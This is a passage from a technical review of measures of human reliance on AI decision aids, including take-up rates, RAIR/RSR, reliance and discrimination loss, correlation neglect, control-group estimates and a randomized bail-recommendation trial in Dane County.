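The researchers chose the two extremes on purpose. With the accuracies in this experiment, the opposing-advice rate could range from about 12 to 62 percent, and the aids ranged from 26 to 57. Programs trained on real data will mostly lie closer together, and the closer they are, the smaller the fall in take-up that cancels the less persuasive one's advantage. If a bank replaces a program that contradicts its loan officers in 30 percent of cases with one that does so in 40 percent, a fall in take-up from 40 to 30 percent cancels the gain in influence. Even in this experiment, the complementary and random-error aids, 12.5 points apart in *d*, didn't differ significantly in overall influence. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast may be less severe for real aids and call for experiments with finer steps between them.

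The choice of participants also limits the result. They were Americans from an online platform, more educated and more liberal than the population as a whole, and spent about 21 minutes on the whole session. None of them had to answer for a decision about a real defendant. A judge with years of experience in bail hearings probably has firmer opinions than a participant who has just read eight facts about a stranger, which would lower take-up of every aid. The drop could be largest for an aid that contradicts her where she feels surest. She may also err on different cases from the online participants, so an aid that complements them might make judgments fairly similar to hers. Researchers would have to map judges' errors to find out.

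## Whether advice is taken in the right cases

By the usual definition, people show *appropriate reliance* on an aid when they follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. For opposing advice, the good take-up (*g*) and the bad take-up (*b*) already cover both halves of this. Many experiments report the same information under names that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023):

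- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** covers the cases in which the initial decision is wrong and the advice is correct. It is the share in which the person switches to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** covers the cases in which the initial decision is right and the advice is wrong. It is the share in which the person keeps the initial decision.

On a yes/no question, opposing advice is correct exactly when the initial decision is wrong. RAIR is therefore *g*, and RSR is 1 − *b*. The person who adopted 10 of 20 correct pieces of opposing advice and 3 of 10 wrong pieces has a RAIR of 50 percent and an RSR of 70 percent.

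RAIR and RSR need to be read together because someone who adopts all opposing advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who ignores the aid has the reverse. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives *g* − *b*, the difference between the rates at which people adopt good and bad advice.

With more than two options, RAIR still equals *g*. RSR can differ from 1 − *b*, however, because *b* counts cases in which the person and the aid give different wrong answers, and RSR leaves them out.

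### One person, three scores

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* examined 22 experiments that counted whether people took advice in the right cases. Ten reported RAIR and nine RSR. Thirteen reported "over-reliance" and eight "under-reliance", and these two terms have several definitions. (The review left out experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so its counts don't show how common those measures are in the field.)

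The table applies three definitions to the same person. As before, the person's first answer is right in 65 of 100 cases and the aid's answer is right in 75. They disagree in 30 cases and make the same mistake in 15.

| What the study divides by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all correct advice | 18 / 25 = 72% | 10 / 75 = 13% |
| Wrong opposing advice, or correct opposing advice | 3 / 10 = 30% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
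| All opposing advice | 3 / 30 = 10% | 10 / 30 = 33% |

This person is far too trusting by the first definition but mainly too stubborn by the other two. The first definition counts the 15 shared mistakes as over-reliance, although the person made them before seeing any advice. Someone who never looked at the advice would still score 60 percent by that definition. Schemmer and colleagues introduced their ratios partly to avoid this problem.

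The review calls the first definition the "traditional view" and found it in ten experiments. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The review's appendix divides by all opposing advice, as in the last row.

### Good bets that lose

All these scores depend on whether each piece of advice turned out to be right. Suppose an aid contradicts a doctor in a type of case where it is right nine times out of ten. She follows its advice, and this time it is wrong. Under every definition above, her decision lowers her score, although following the advice was the better choice given what she could know.

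Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition mixes up the difficulty of judging how likely the aid is to be right with the difficulty of choosing well given that judgment. The definition also treats all errors alike, whether the aid and the person were about equally likely to be right or one was clearly more likely to be.

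They also point to a contradiction in the literature. People with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. But when researchers sort the errors, most come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too much. The person in the table shows both patterns. Of the 28 final errors, 18 match wrong advice, but following the aid every time would have left only 25 errors.

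Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the aid's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. Their framework has these parts:

- The **reliance level** is the probability that a person chooses the aid's answer when it differs from their own. This is the take-up rate. The *appropriate* reliance level is the take-up rate of the ideal decision-maker, and people over-rely if theirs is higher and under-rely if it is lower.
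- The **rational baseline** is the better of two simple policies, always following the aid or always keeping one's own answer.
- The **rational benchmark** is the expected score of the ideal decision-maker.
- The **reliance loss** is what a person loses by following the aid too often or too seldom. To find it, Guo and colleagues work out the best score possible at the person's actual take-up rate, which means following the aid where its advantage is greatest. The loss is the benchmark minus that score.
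- The **discrimination loss** is what a person loses by following the aid in the wrong cases. It is the best score possible at the person's take-up rate minus the person's actual score.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, so a loss of 1 equals the full gain that ideal use of the advice could bring.

Suppose a person and a decision aid disagree on 100 yes/no questions. The aid is right with probability 0.9 on 40 of them and 0.3 on the other 60. Always following the aid gives 36 + 18 = 54 correct decisions on average, and never following it gives 46, so the baseline is the higher figure, 54. The ideal decision-maker follows the aid on the 40 and rejects it on the 60, which gives 36 + 42 = 78, or 24 more than the baseline.

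| What the person does | Correct decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the aid in exactly the right 40 cases | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it in 40%, chosen at random | 49.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Follows it in 70%, chosen at random | 51.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Always follows it | 54 | 1 | 0 |

The person in the second row does worse than the baseline despite following the aid exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker, so the whole loss of 28.8 decisions is discrimination loss.

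The ideal decision-maker would look flawed under the older measures. She takes 36 of the 54 correct pieces of opposing advice, a RAIR of 67 percent, and rejects 42 of the 46 wrong ones, an RSR of 91 percent. A study that expects 100 percent on both would count 18 cases of under-reliance and 4 of over-reliance.

The table also shows a limit of the framework. Someone who can't tell the two kinds of case apart does better the more often they follow the aid, so the "appropriate" level of 40 percent is bad advice for them. The person who always follows the aid has a discrimination loss of zero without discriminating at all, because they never choose which cases to follow it in. The two losses describe how a person falls short of the ideal, but not which change would help them next. Guo and colleagues accept that a change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

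### Three experiments reexamined

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments and changed the interpretation of each.

In the first experiment, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. They concluded that people performed better, and followed the AI more, as it gave them more information. The reanalysis found that every group would have done better by always following the AI. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from having the participants' answers as well as the AI's. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to showing that people and the AI together could beat the AI alone, whatever explanations people received.

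Losses also need careful interpretation when the benchmark is close to the baseline, because the shortfall is divided by the gap between them. If people finish 10 points below the benchmark, their total loss is 5 when ideal use of the advice adds 2 points, and 0.5 when it adds 20.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) had participants answer multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't help further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues conclude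 that explanations should help people recognize where an AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting how much they trust it in general.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) had people predict whether defendants would be arrested again. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who saw the AI's prediction from the start and people who first answered alone. Guo and colleagues compared each group with its own baseline and benchmark, and found that the people who had answered alone first did better. They also found that people gained more from the AI when they gave probabilities than when they made yes/no predictions.

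The benchmark is harder to calculate in these reanalyses than in the invented example, because a real experiment shows how each case turned out but not how likely that outcome was. Guo and colleagues calculate it in two ways. For the higher estimate, they treat the experiment's data as complete knowledge, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knows the right answer to every case. This is the hindsight standard they set out to replace, and on yes/no questions it equals the accuracy ceiling from the section on accuracy gains. For the lower estimate, they group similar cases and find which answer was more often right in each group.

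The main results use the higher estimate, though Guo and colleagues report that the lower estimate supports the same conclusions. Some of the discrimination loss in those results probably comes from cases nobody could have told apart in advance.

### When being selective makes things worse

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) reports that someone may do worse by choosing when to follow an aid than by always following it. This finding is much older than current AI. The 2013 date is for the online copy, but the paper seems to date from about 1989, and its most recent reference is from 1988.

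Lehner and his coauthors consider an aid that is right 70 percent of the time and a person who is right 60 percent of the time when working alone. The person reads the advice first, thinks it over and accepts it half the time, whether or not it is correct. After rejecting it, the person has less time to solve the problem and is right only 40 percent of the time. Together they are right 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 55 percent of the time, less often than either alone.

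The result falls below the person's own 60 percent because of the lost time. If the person were still right 60 percent of the time after rejecting advice, the result would be 65 percent, which is better than the person alone but worse than the aid.

Some ability to tell good advice from bad helps, but it may not be enough to match the aid alone. If the person accepts 70 percent of the correct advice and 30 percent of the wrong advice, accuracy rises to about 66 percent, still below the aid's 70 percent. In another example, the aid is right only 55 percent of the time, but the person accepts 90 percent of its correct advice and 10 percent of its wrong advice. Together they reach 68 percent, more than either alone.

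People can also choose well by recognizing which problems they are likely to get wrong. Suppose a person can predict with 70 percent reliability whether they would solve a problem, works alone when they expect to succeed, and otherwise takes the aid's advice without question. They would be right 74 percent of the time.

Lehner and colleagues argue that, without evidence to the contrary, researchers should assume that people can't tell good advice from bad. Otherwise they would be claiming that the less accurate party can judge the more accurate one before solving the problem. This warning is sensible but too strong as a general rule, because the less accurate party can know things that the more accurate one doesn't, as the participants with the complementary aid did. Lehner and colleagues themselves suspected that building aids to imitate human experts might be a mistake, since such an aid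 tends to be right in the cases the person already gets right.

### How often people agree and how accurate they can be

RAIR, RSR and the losses defined by Guo and colleagues all require the person's own answer, which some experiments don't collect. For these experiments, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues start from the agreement fraction, which they call adherence (*AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, 2025).

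On yes/no questions, the agreement fraction (*A*) and the aid's accuracy (*a*) limit how accurate the final decisions can be:

highest accuracy = 1 − |A − a|

lowest accuracy = |A + a − 1|

Suppose the aid is right in 75 of 100 cases and the person's final decisions match it in 83. The person is then right in at most 92 cases, if all 17 overruled recommendations were wrong, and in at least 58, if all 17 were correct.

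A person can reach 100 percent accuracy only if *A*, the rate at which they agree with the aid, equals *a*, the aid's accuracy. To beat the aid, they must agree with it more than 2*a* − 1 of the time. If the aid is right 90 percent of the time, anyone who overrules more than 20 percent of its advice must do worse than the aid, because fewer than half of those overrulings can be right.

People can reach the same accuracy by relying on advice in different ways. In one hypothetical example, an aid is right 70 percent of the time, and people agree with it half the time and are right half the time. Two new kinds of explanation each raise people's accuracy to 60 percent. With the first, agreement falls to 30 percent, and people agree with the aid only when it is correct. With the second, agreement rises to 90 percent, and people overrule the aid only when it is correct. A study that reported only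 accuracy would make the two explanations look equally good.

Schoeffer and colleagues measure the quality of reliance (*Q*) on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest accuracy people could have at their rate of agreement with the AI and 1 is the highest. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021), people agreed with an AI 85.9 percent of the time and were right 61.5 percent of the time, compared with about 67.4 percent for the AI. Their *Q* was 0.29. They wrongly overruled the AI in 10.0 percent of all decisions and rightly overruled it in 4.1 percent. In another experiment, people who received no explanations agreed with an AI 59.6 percent of the time and had a *Q* of 0.53.

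Schoeffer and colleagues' formula for *Q* contains the AI's accuracy, and so does the score people would get by chance. They nevertheless say that accuracy doesn't affect *Q*, and that researchers can therefore compare *Q* across studies. Whenever people agree with an aid more often than it is right, overruling it at random gives a *Q* of 1 − *a*, where *a* is the aid's accuracy. That is 0.33 and 0.43 for these two experiments, so people in the first did slightly worse than chance and people in the second did somewhat better. The difference in the AIs' accuracy accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.24 difference between the scores.

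They also define over-reliance as agreeing with an aid more often than it is right, which can contradict Guo and colleagues' definition. The person in the table of three definitions agreed with the aid 83 percent of the time, but the aid was right only 75 percent of the time, so by this standard the person over-relies. Yet the person took only 13 of 30 pieces of opposing advice (43 percent), while the aid was right in 20 of them (67 percent), so by Guo and colleagues' higher estimate the person under-relies. The 15 shared mistakes again cause the difference.

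People's decisions can become less accurate even when their rate of agreement with an aid moves closer to the aid's accuracy. In Schoeffer and colleagues' second experiment, explanations that highlighted gender-related features lowered agreement from 59.6 to 56.5 percent, closer to the aid's accuracy of 57.1 percent. Schoeffer and colleagues count this as a better quantity of reliance, but participants' accuracy fell from 59.5 to 58.0 percent.

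Small experiments can also mislead, because people who can't tell good advice from bad may beat an aid by luck, even though they never do so on average. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an aid is right in seven of ten cases and a person agrees with it in seven chosen at random, the person beats the aid 18 percent of the time.

### When the person and the AI share evidence

None of these measures explains why people follow advice in the wrong cases. One possible reason is that they treat an AI's agreement as new evidence even when it is based on evidence they have already used. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia because of a shadow on an X-ray, and a program reports pneumonia because of the same shadow. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice. Economists call this error *correlation neglect*.

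Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of this mistake for yes/no questions. The person and the AI each have some pieces of evidence, and the *overlap* (λ) is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Each side sums up its evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50 percent, 0.4 at 60 percent, 1.4 at 80 percent and 3.9 at 98 percent, and negative values favor no. The person answers yes if

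w_H × (own log-odds) + w_A × (AI's log-odds) > 0

The weights depend on how informative each side's evidence is (τ_H for the person, τ_A for the AI) and on two features of the person. *Awareness* (α) runs from 0, for someone who ignores the overlap, to 1, for someone who allows for it fully. *Trust* (β) multiplies the weight on the AI, and its ideal value is 1.

w_H = (τ_H − ατ_Aλ) / (τ_H − α²τ_Aλ²)

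w_A = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²τ_Aλ²)

Someone unaware of the overlap between her evidence and the AI's gives her own a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of β, however large the overlap is. If she trusts the AI fully (β = 1) and both are equally informative, her yes/no decisions match the ideal ones, because the ideal weights are also equal. She is still too confident in those decisions. Ignoring the overlap makes her less accurate when one source is more informative than the other.

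A weak AI can make a person's decisions worse if she ignores the overlap between its evidence and hers. In one example, she is right 76.0 percent of the time alone, and the AI's evidence is 40 percent as informative as hers and overlaps it by 90 percent. The AI alone is right 67.3 percent of the time. If she trusts it fully and ignores the overlap, the formulas give 75.2 percent for her final decisions. With that much overlap, trusting the AI this way lowers her accuracy whenever its evidence is less than 80 percent as informative as hers. If she gives the AI only half the ideal trust, the threshold falls to 60 percent, so distrust can protect someone who counts shared evidence twice. A strong enough AI is more accurate alone than the two are together.

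The model also gives a formula for how often advice changes a decision:

switching rate = Φ(√(τ_H/2)) + Φ(z) − 2Φ₂(√(τ_H/2), z; ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the person's initial accuracy and the second is her final accuracy, where *z* measures the strength of the combined evidence relative to its noise. Φ₂ gives the probability that she is right both times, which depends on the correlation (ρ) between her own evidence and the combined evidence. The formula works because a yes/no decision has changed exactly when she was right once and wrong once. The person who went from 65 to 72 correct decisions was right both times in 62 cases, so she changed 65 + 72 − (2 × 62) = 13 decisions.

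This is the gross switching rate. In the model both weights are positive, so a person never changes a decision that the advice confirms, and the rate equals *d* × *s*.

### How much weight people gave an AI

Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on math, physics and moral reasoning with help from an AI. They based their estimates on 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers who answered, saw the AI's response, then answered again. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other used Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta.

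| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| People with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Estimated overlap with people's evidence | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Across the two groups, workers improved from 61.2 to 82.4 percent, yet they gave the AI only 28.5 percent of the ideal weight (95 percent confidence interval 24.6 to 32.2 percent). Overlap was so low (about 0.20 in math and close to zero in moral reasoning) that the data provide little evidence about how well people allow for it, although they rule out complete neglect.

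People with GPT-4o took its advice in about 70 percent of disagreements, even though they gave it only about a quarter of the ideal weight. This is possible because the weight applies to log-odds, so advice that is very likely to be right can change a person's answer even with a small weight. If the AI is 98 percent likely to be right, its log-odds of 3.9 shrink to 1.1. That still outweighs the view of a person who is 60 percent sure of another answer (log-odds of 0.4), but not of one who is 80 percent sure (1.4). The ideal person would switch in both cases.

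Calling it distrust when workers discount the AI's answers assumes that they could tell how reliable the AI was on each question. Kong and colleagues estimated that reliability by having the model answer the same question up to 50 times, but a worker saw only one conversation. Someone who can't tell the questions the AI nearly always gets right from those it often gets wrong has good reason to discount its answers.

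Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that picks whichever answer is more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92 percent of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 percent. With Llama-3.1-8b, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the actual workers. They suggest that the workers did better because they could read the AI's reasoning and judge it, which the rule couldn't do.

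The estimates describe how people used two AI systems released in 2024, which much more capable ones have since replaced. Under the model, giving a stronger AI's advice too little weight would hurt results more, and people with a stronger AI would be less likely to beat the AI alone.

### Matching the costs to the losses

Kong and colleagues divide the accuracy that people lose, compared with ideal use of the AI, into two parts. The *correlation-neglect cost* is what a person would still lose if she trusted the AI fully but misjudged how much its evidence overlaps with hers. The *undertrust cost* is the additional loss from giving the AI too little weight. The undertrust cost can be negative when a weak AI shares much of her evidence, because distrusting the AI then makes her more accurate.

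They attribute Guo and colleagues' reliance loss to the undertrust cost, and the discrimination loss to the correlation-neglect cost. The match is only approximate, because too little trust also changes *which* advice a person takes, for example when someone gives the AI 0.285 of the ideal weight and faces two disagreements with no overlapping evidence.

| | AI's log-odds | After the discount | Person's log-odds | Her choice | Chance that the AI is right |
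|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4.0 | 1.14 | 1.5 | keeps her answer | 92% |
| Case 2 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.2 | follows the AI | 65% |

She follows the AI in one of the two cases, but if she could follow it only once, she should do so in case 1. Guo and colleagues' method therefore gives her a discrimination loss, although there is no overlap for her to misjudge. A large discrimination loss in an experiment could mean that people can't tell good advice from bad, or that they discount all advice and keep their own answer whenever they feel sure.

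## What people would have decided without the advice

Every measure of influence compares a decision made with advice to the decision the same person would have made without it, but only one of those decisions is ever made. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a loan officer who decides an application with an AI's help. Nobody can observe what she would have decided without the AI. A researcher can, however, run the AI on any past case and see its answer.

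Researchers estimate what people would have decided without the advice by asking them to decide before seeing it, by having a control group decide the same cases without it, or by predicting the unaided decision with a statistical model. Each method can make it look as if the advice influenced a decision when it did not, or hide a real influence.

### Asking before advising

Most experiments so far have asked people for their own decision before showing them the advice. This gives researchers an initial decision for every case, so they can count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. But answering first may change how people treat the advice. Someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it, and someone who has worked through a case has more to check the advice against. In many workplaces the advice is on the screen from the start, so people there may not follow it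 at the rate measured in these experiments.

In 2021, Fogliato and colleagues tested whether asking people to answer before they see the advice changes the results. In their study, 531 online workers each predicted whether 40 people sentenced in Pennsylvania would be arrested again within three years of release. Participants learned the true outcome for the first 14 profiles and received a statistical model's prediction for the rest. Some saw the prediction together with the profile, while others answered first and could revise after seeing it. The two groups' accuracy did not clearly differ, which suggests that asking first does little harm to the measurement. But if Guo and colleagues are right that the people who answered first used the advice better, experiments that ask first somewhat overstate how well people would use advice at work.

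In the two experiments of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged legal cases from testimonies. One group judged and then saw an AI's assessment, and the other saw the assessment and then judged. When the AI was wrong, judgments made before seeing its assessment were closer to the testimonies than judgments made after. This mainly shows that wrong advice does harm, because it compares unaided judgments with aided ones. To learn whether asking people to judge first protects them, one would have to compare the final judgments of both groups.

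Some medical studies leave a gap between the two decisions. In an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, which *Beyond AI advice* reused, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of bowel lesions. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same clips with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The gap makes doctors less likely to defend their first answer, but doctors don't always give the same answer to the same video twice.

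Suppose a doctor ignores the AI but answers 10 of 100 videos differently the second time. If she agrees with the AI on 70 videos each time, five of the ten changes must be toward its answer and five away from it. The AI contradicted 30 of her first answers, so her take-up rate is 5 / 30, or 17 percent, for advice she never used. Overall influence is correctly zero. The reversal rate of 7 percent is a useful warning sign, because it is far above the roughly 1.5 percent that is typical when the second decision comes straight after the first.

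### Comparing with a control group

A control group avoids asking anyone twice. Suppose 100 people decide a yes/no case without advice, and 60 of them give the answer that the aid would have recommended. Another 100 people see the recommendation, and 74 of them give that answer. If the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, about 60 people in the second group would have agreed with the aid anyway. The advice therefore won over 14 of the remaining 40:

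estimated take-up = (agreement among the advised − agreement in the control group) / (1 − agreement in the control group)

= (0.74 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 35 percent

Economists call this the *persuasion rate*. DellaVigna and Kaplan used it in *The Fox News Effect* (2007) to estimate how many viewers Fox News had persuaded to vote Republican, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow used it in a 2010 review to compare different kinds of persuasion. Their version also accounts for people who never receive the message. If only 70 of the 100 advised people had read the recommendation, about 28 of them would have disagreed with it at first, and the 14 switches would be a take-up rate of 50 percent among readers.

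The estimate is a net figure, since switches away from the advice cancel switches toward it. If the advice also pushed 2 of the 100 people away from an answer they would otherwise have given, 16 people must have switched to it, and the true take-up rate was 16 / 40, or 40 percent. In general,

estimated take-up = s − r × (1 − d) / d

where *s*, *r* and *d* are the true take-up, reversal and opposing-advice rates. The last term is small when the aid contradicts people often and large when it seldom does. If advice drives away 1.5 percent of the people who would have agreed with it, the estimate is about 2 points too low when the aid contradicts 40 percent of people, but 13.5 points too low when it contradicts 10 percent. (Only reversals that the advice causes matter here. Slips and second thoughts don't bias the estimate, because nobody in either group decides twice.)

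Estimates of take-up are also less precise when an aid rarely contradicts people. If it contradicts 10 percent of them, an error of 2 percentage points in the advised group's agreement moves the estimated take-up rate by 20 points. A control group therefore works best for aids that often disagree with people. It can't measure any one person's habits.

Researchers can estimate take-up separately for right and wrong advice. On yes/no questions where the aid is right, agreeing with it means being right, so the take-up of right advice is the rise in accuracy divided by the share of the control group who were wrong. Where the aid is wrong, the take-up of wrong advice is the fall in accuracy divided by the share of the control group who were right.

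### When the estimate is made case by case

*Beyond AI advice* calculates take-up rates for ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. In six, each person decided the same cases with and without advice, so the researchers could count switches directly. The other four (reviews of beers, books and hotels, and news headlines) had only a control group to compare with, so the researchers applied the formula above to each case and averaged the results.

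Single cases often give strange values. If everyone in the control group agrees with the aid, the formula divides by zero. If agreement happens to be lower among the advised, the result is negative. The researchers set the take-up rate to zero in both situations. (They did the same for rates above 100 percent, but on a yes/no question the formula can't produce one.)

Setting negative values to zero raises the average because it removes chance decreases in agreement but keeps chance increases. Suppose advice has no effect, each group has five people per case, and everyone is equally likely to choose either answer. The average take-up rate should be zero, but setting negative values to zero makes it 19 percent. Five is a realistic group size, since five unaided people judged each hotel review. With 90 people in each group, about as many as judged each book review, the false take-up rate shrinks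 to roughly 5 percent.

Counting unanimous cases as zeros has the opposite effect and lowers the average. If there is nobody to persuade in half of the cases, and people take opposing advice 40 percent of the time in the other half, the average is 20 percent. It would be better to leave the unanimous cases out, just as one leaves out a person whom the aid never contradicts. It would be better still to add up the changes over all cases, including negative ones, and divide by the total number of people who could have changed. Which of the two errors is larger probably differs between datasets.

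Across all ten datasets, people adopted opposing advice 34 percent of the time when it was correct and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Six of the datasets include people's real initial decisions, which limits the error the rule can introduce. The 20 percent figure in particular still deserves some caution, because wrongly counting people as having adopted the advice even 5 percent of the time would account for a quarter of it.

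### Keeping the judgments separate

Unaided decisions can also be useful in their own right. *Beyond AI advice* mainly compares advice with a procedure in which nobody sees any advice. A person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

This procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95 percent interval 3.73 to 5.27). The difference comes from how disagreements were resolved. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person chose the AI's answer 71 percent of the time, while people who received that answer as advice adopted it 34 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who received it as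 advice. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases.

The 71 percent means that most other people get these cases right by themselves. It isn't a sign of greater openness to the AI, since the second person never learns what the AI recommended. Someone who has made an unusual mistake seems to be a poor judge of the advice that would correct it, while the second person doesn't have to judge any advice.

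The procedure needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, so some of the gain may come from extra human work. It might be fairer to compare it with an aid whose disagreements also go to a second reader. The researchers also only simulated the tiebreaks, by pairing recorded unaided decisions. A doctor who knows that a colleague and a program have disagreed may look at a scan differently. The procedure also needs people who are competent at the task. It did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all on the hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51 percent of the time.

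### Over-reliance without initial decisions

Courts in Los Angeles get up to 30,000 requests a year to rule against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit over a debt. A court attorney has about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant that recommends whether to mark each requirement as met and cites the relevant passages (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). They randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant.

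Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without it, averaged across the requirements, and about a quarter faster. They were nominally more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by 1 to 3 points.

The assisted students gave no answers before seeing a recommendation, so Worledge and colleagues used the unassisted students to define over-reliance. They counted a case as over-reliance when the assistant was wrong about a requirement, the assisted student followed it, and unassisted students got the answer right. Mistakes that students would have made anyway therefore don't count.

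Applying this definition to matched pairs of students would give too high a figure. Suppose the assistant has no influence, so students answer 70 percent of the questions it gets wrong correctly, with or without it. The assisted student will still be wrong and her unassisted partner right in 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percent, of pairs. The opposite result is just as common, but the definition doesn't count it. The paper's charts avoid this problem by comparing how many of the questions the assistant got wrong each group answered correctly. Assisted students got most of them right, but tended to get slightly fewer right than unassisted students.

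Those comparisons are based on small numbers. The assistant was wrong on 2 to 13 percent of reviews, depending on the requirement, and each group made 204 reviews. For the most serious defects, which should stop a judgment altogether, unassisted students rejected 8 of 11 invalid cases and assisted students rejected 9.

The control group should resemble the court staff who would decide without the assistant, and here it probably doesn't. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. The court's own record is much worse. In a random sample of 92 requests, it rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. The assistant's advantage in catching bad cases might be much larger over hurried staff than over careful students. The assistant might also save less time, if staff use all of their four minutes per case with or without it. Worledge and colleagues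 plan a year-long study in the court itself.

### Predicting the unaided decision

An organization that already uses an aid may have neither initial decisions nor a control group. It could train a model on decisions its staff made before it adopted the aid, then use the model to predict what they would decide now without help.

The prediction will sometimes be wrong, and each wrong prediction looks like a change of mind. A model that gets 10 of 100 decisions wrong, half in each direction, creates as many false switches as the doctor who answers 10 videos differently on a second viewing. If the aid contradicts 30 of the predicted decisions, staff will seem to follow its advice in 5 of those 30 cases, or 17 percent, even if they never open it.

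Errors of this kind are hard to remove with a better model, because people often use information that nobody writes down. D'Amour calls this information "intangibles." If a loan officer rejects an applicant because of something said in the interview, it will look from the records as if she changed her mind for no reason or, if the aid also recommended rejection, as if she took its advice. Habits also change over the years for reasons unrelated to the aid. Prediction is safer as a supplement to a randomized trial, where it can make an estimate more precise without being the only evidence of what people would have decided unaided.

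### A trial with a bail judge

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; final journal version 2025) reports such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, which lets the person go without a deposit. A program called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and nine facts about past offenses to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

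The researchers had this recommendation for every case and randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw it, which makes a control-group estimate possible. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The percentages below follow from the published counts, and the take-up rates are estimates from the formula for control groups.

| | Without the recommendation | With it | Estimated take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
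| Judge agreed with the program, all cases | 69.9% | 75.5% | 19% |
| Judge agreed when it recommended a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% | 23% |
| Judge agreed when it recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% | 15% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | |

The judge took roughly one in five pieces of opposing advice. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points, so the share of opposing advice taken could range from about 5 to 32 percent. The share of people who had to post cash bail hardly changed, because the program made the judge harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, and the two effects nearly canceled out. Someone who compared only the bail rates would have concluded that the judge was ignoring the recommendations.

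Measuring accuracy is harder, because when the judge demands bail, nobody finds out whether the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*.

Randomization gets around it. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 cases in each half of a trial:

| | Without the recommendation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds granted | 750 | 740 |
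| of whom misbehaved | 150 | 138 |
| of whom behaved | 600 | 602 |

Let *G* be the number of people in each half who would behave if the judge let them go. Nobody knows *G*, but it should be about the same in both halves because the cases were split at random. The judge demanded bail from *G* − 600 people who would have behaved without it when there was no recommendation, and from *G* − 602 when there was one. That is 2 fewer unnecessary bail demands, whatever *G* is. Adding the 12 fewer mistaken releases gives 14 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, even though the total number of errors is unknown.

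The argument assumes that the recommendation affects people's behavior only through the judge's decision. This would be false if the judge told them about it. The argument also assumes that recommendations in one half of the cases don't affect decisions in the other half. A judge who sees the program's reasoning every other day may start to think the same way on the days between, in which case the control group is no longer unaided and the estimated influence is too small. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make such spillovers less likely. Finally, the method treats bail as the right decision for anyone who would have misbehaved after a signature bond, even if bail wouldn't have prevented it.

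In the real trial, the recommendations moved the judge's decisions toward the program's in about 6 cases per 100. They made no significant difference to how often the judge erred about missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

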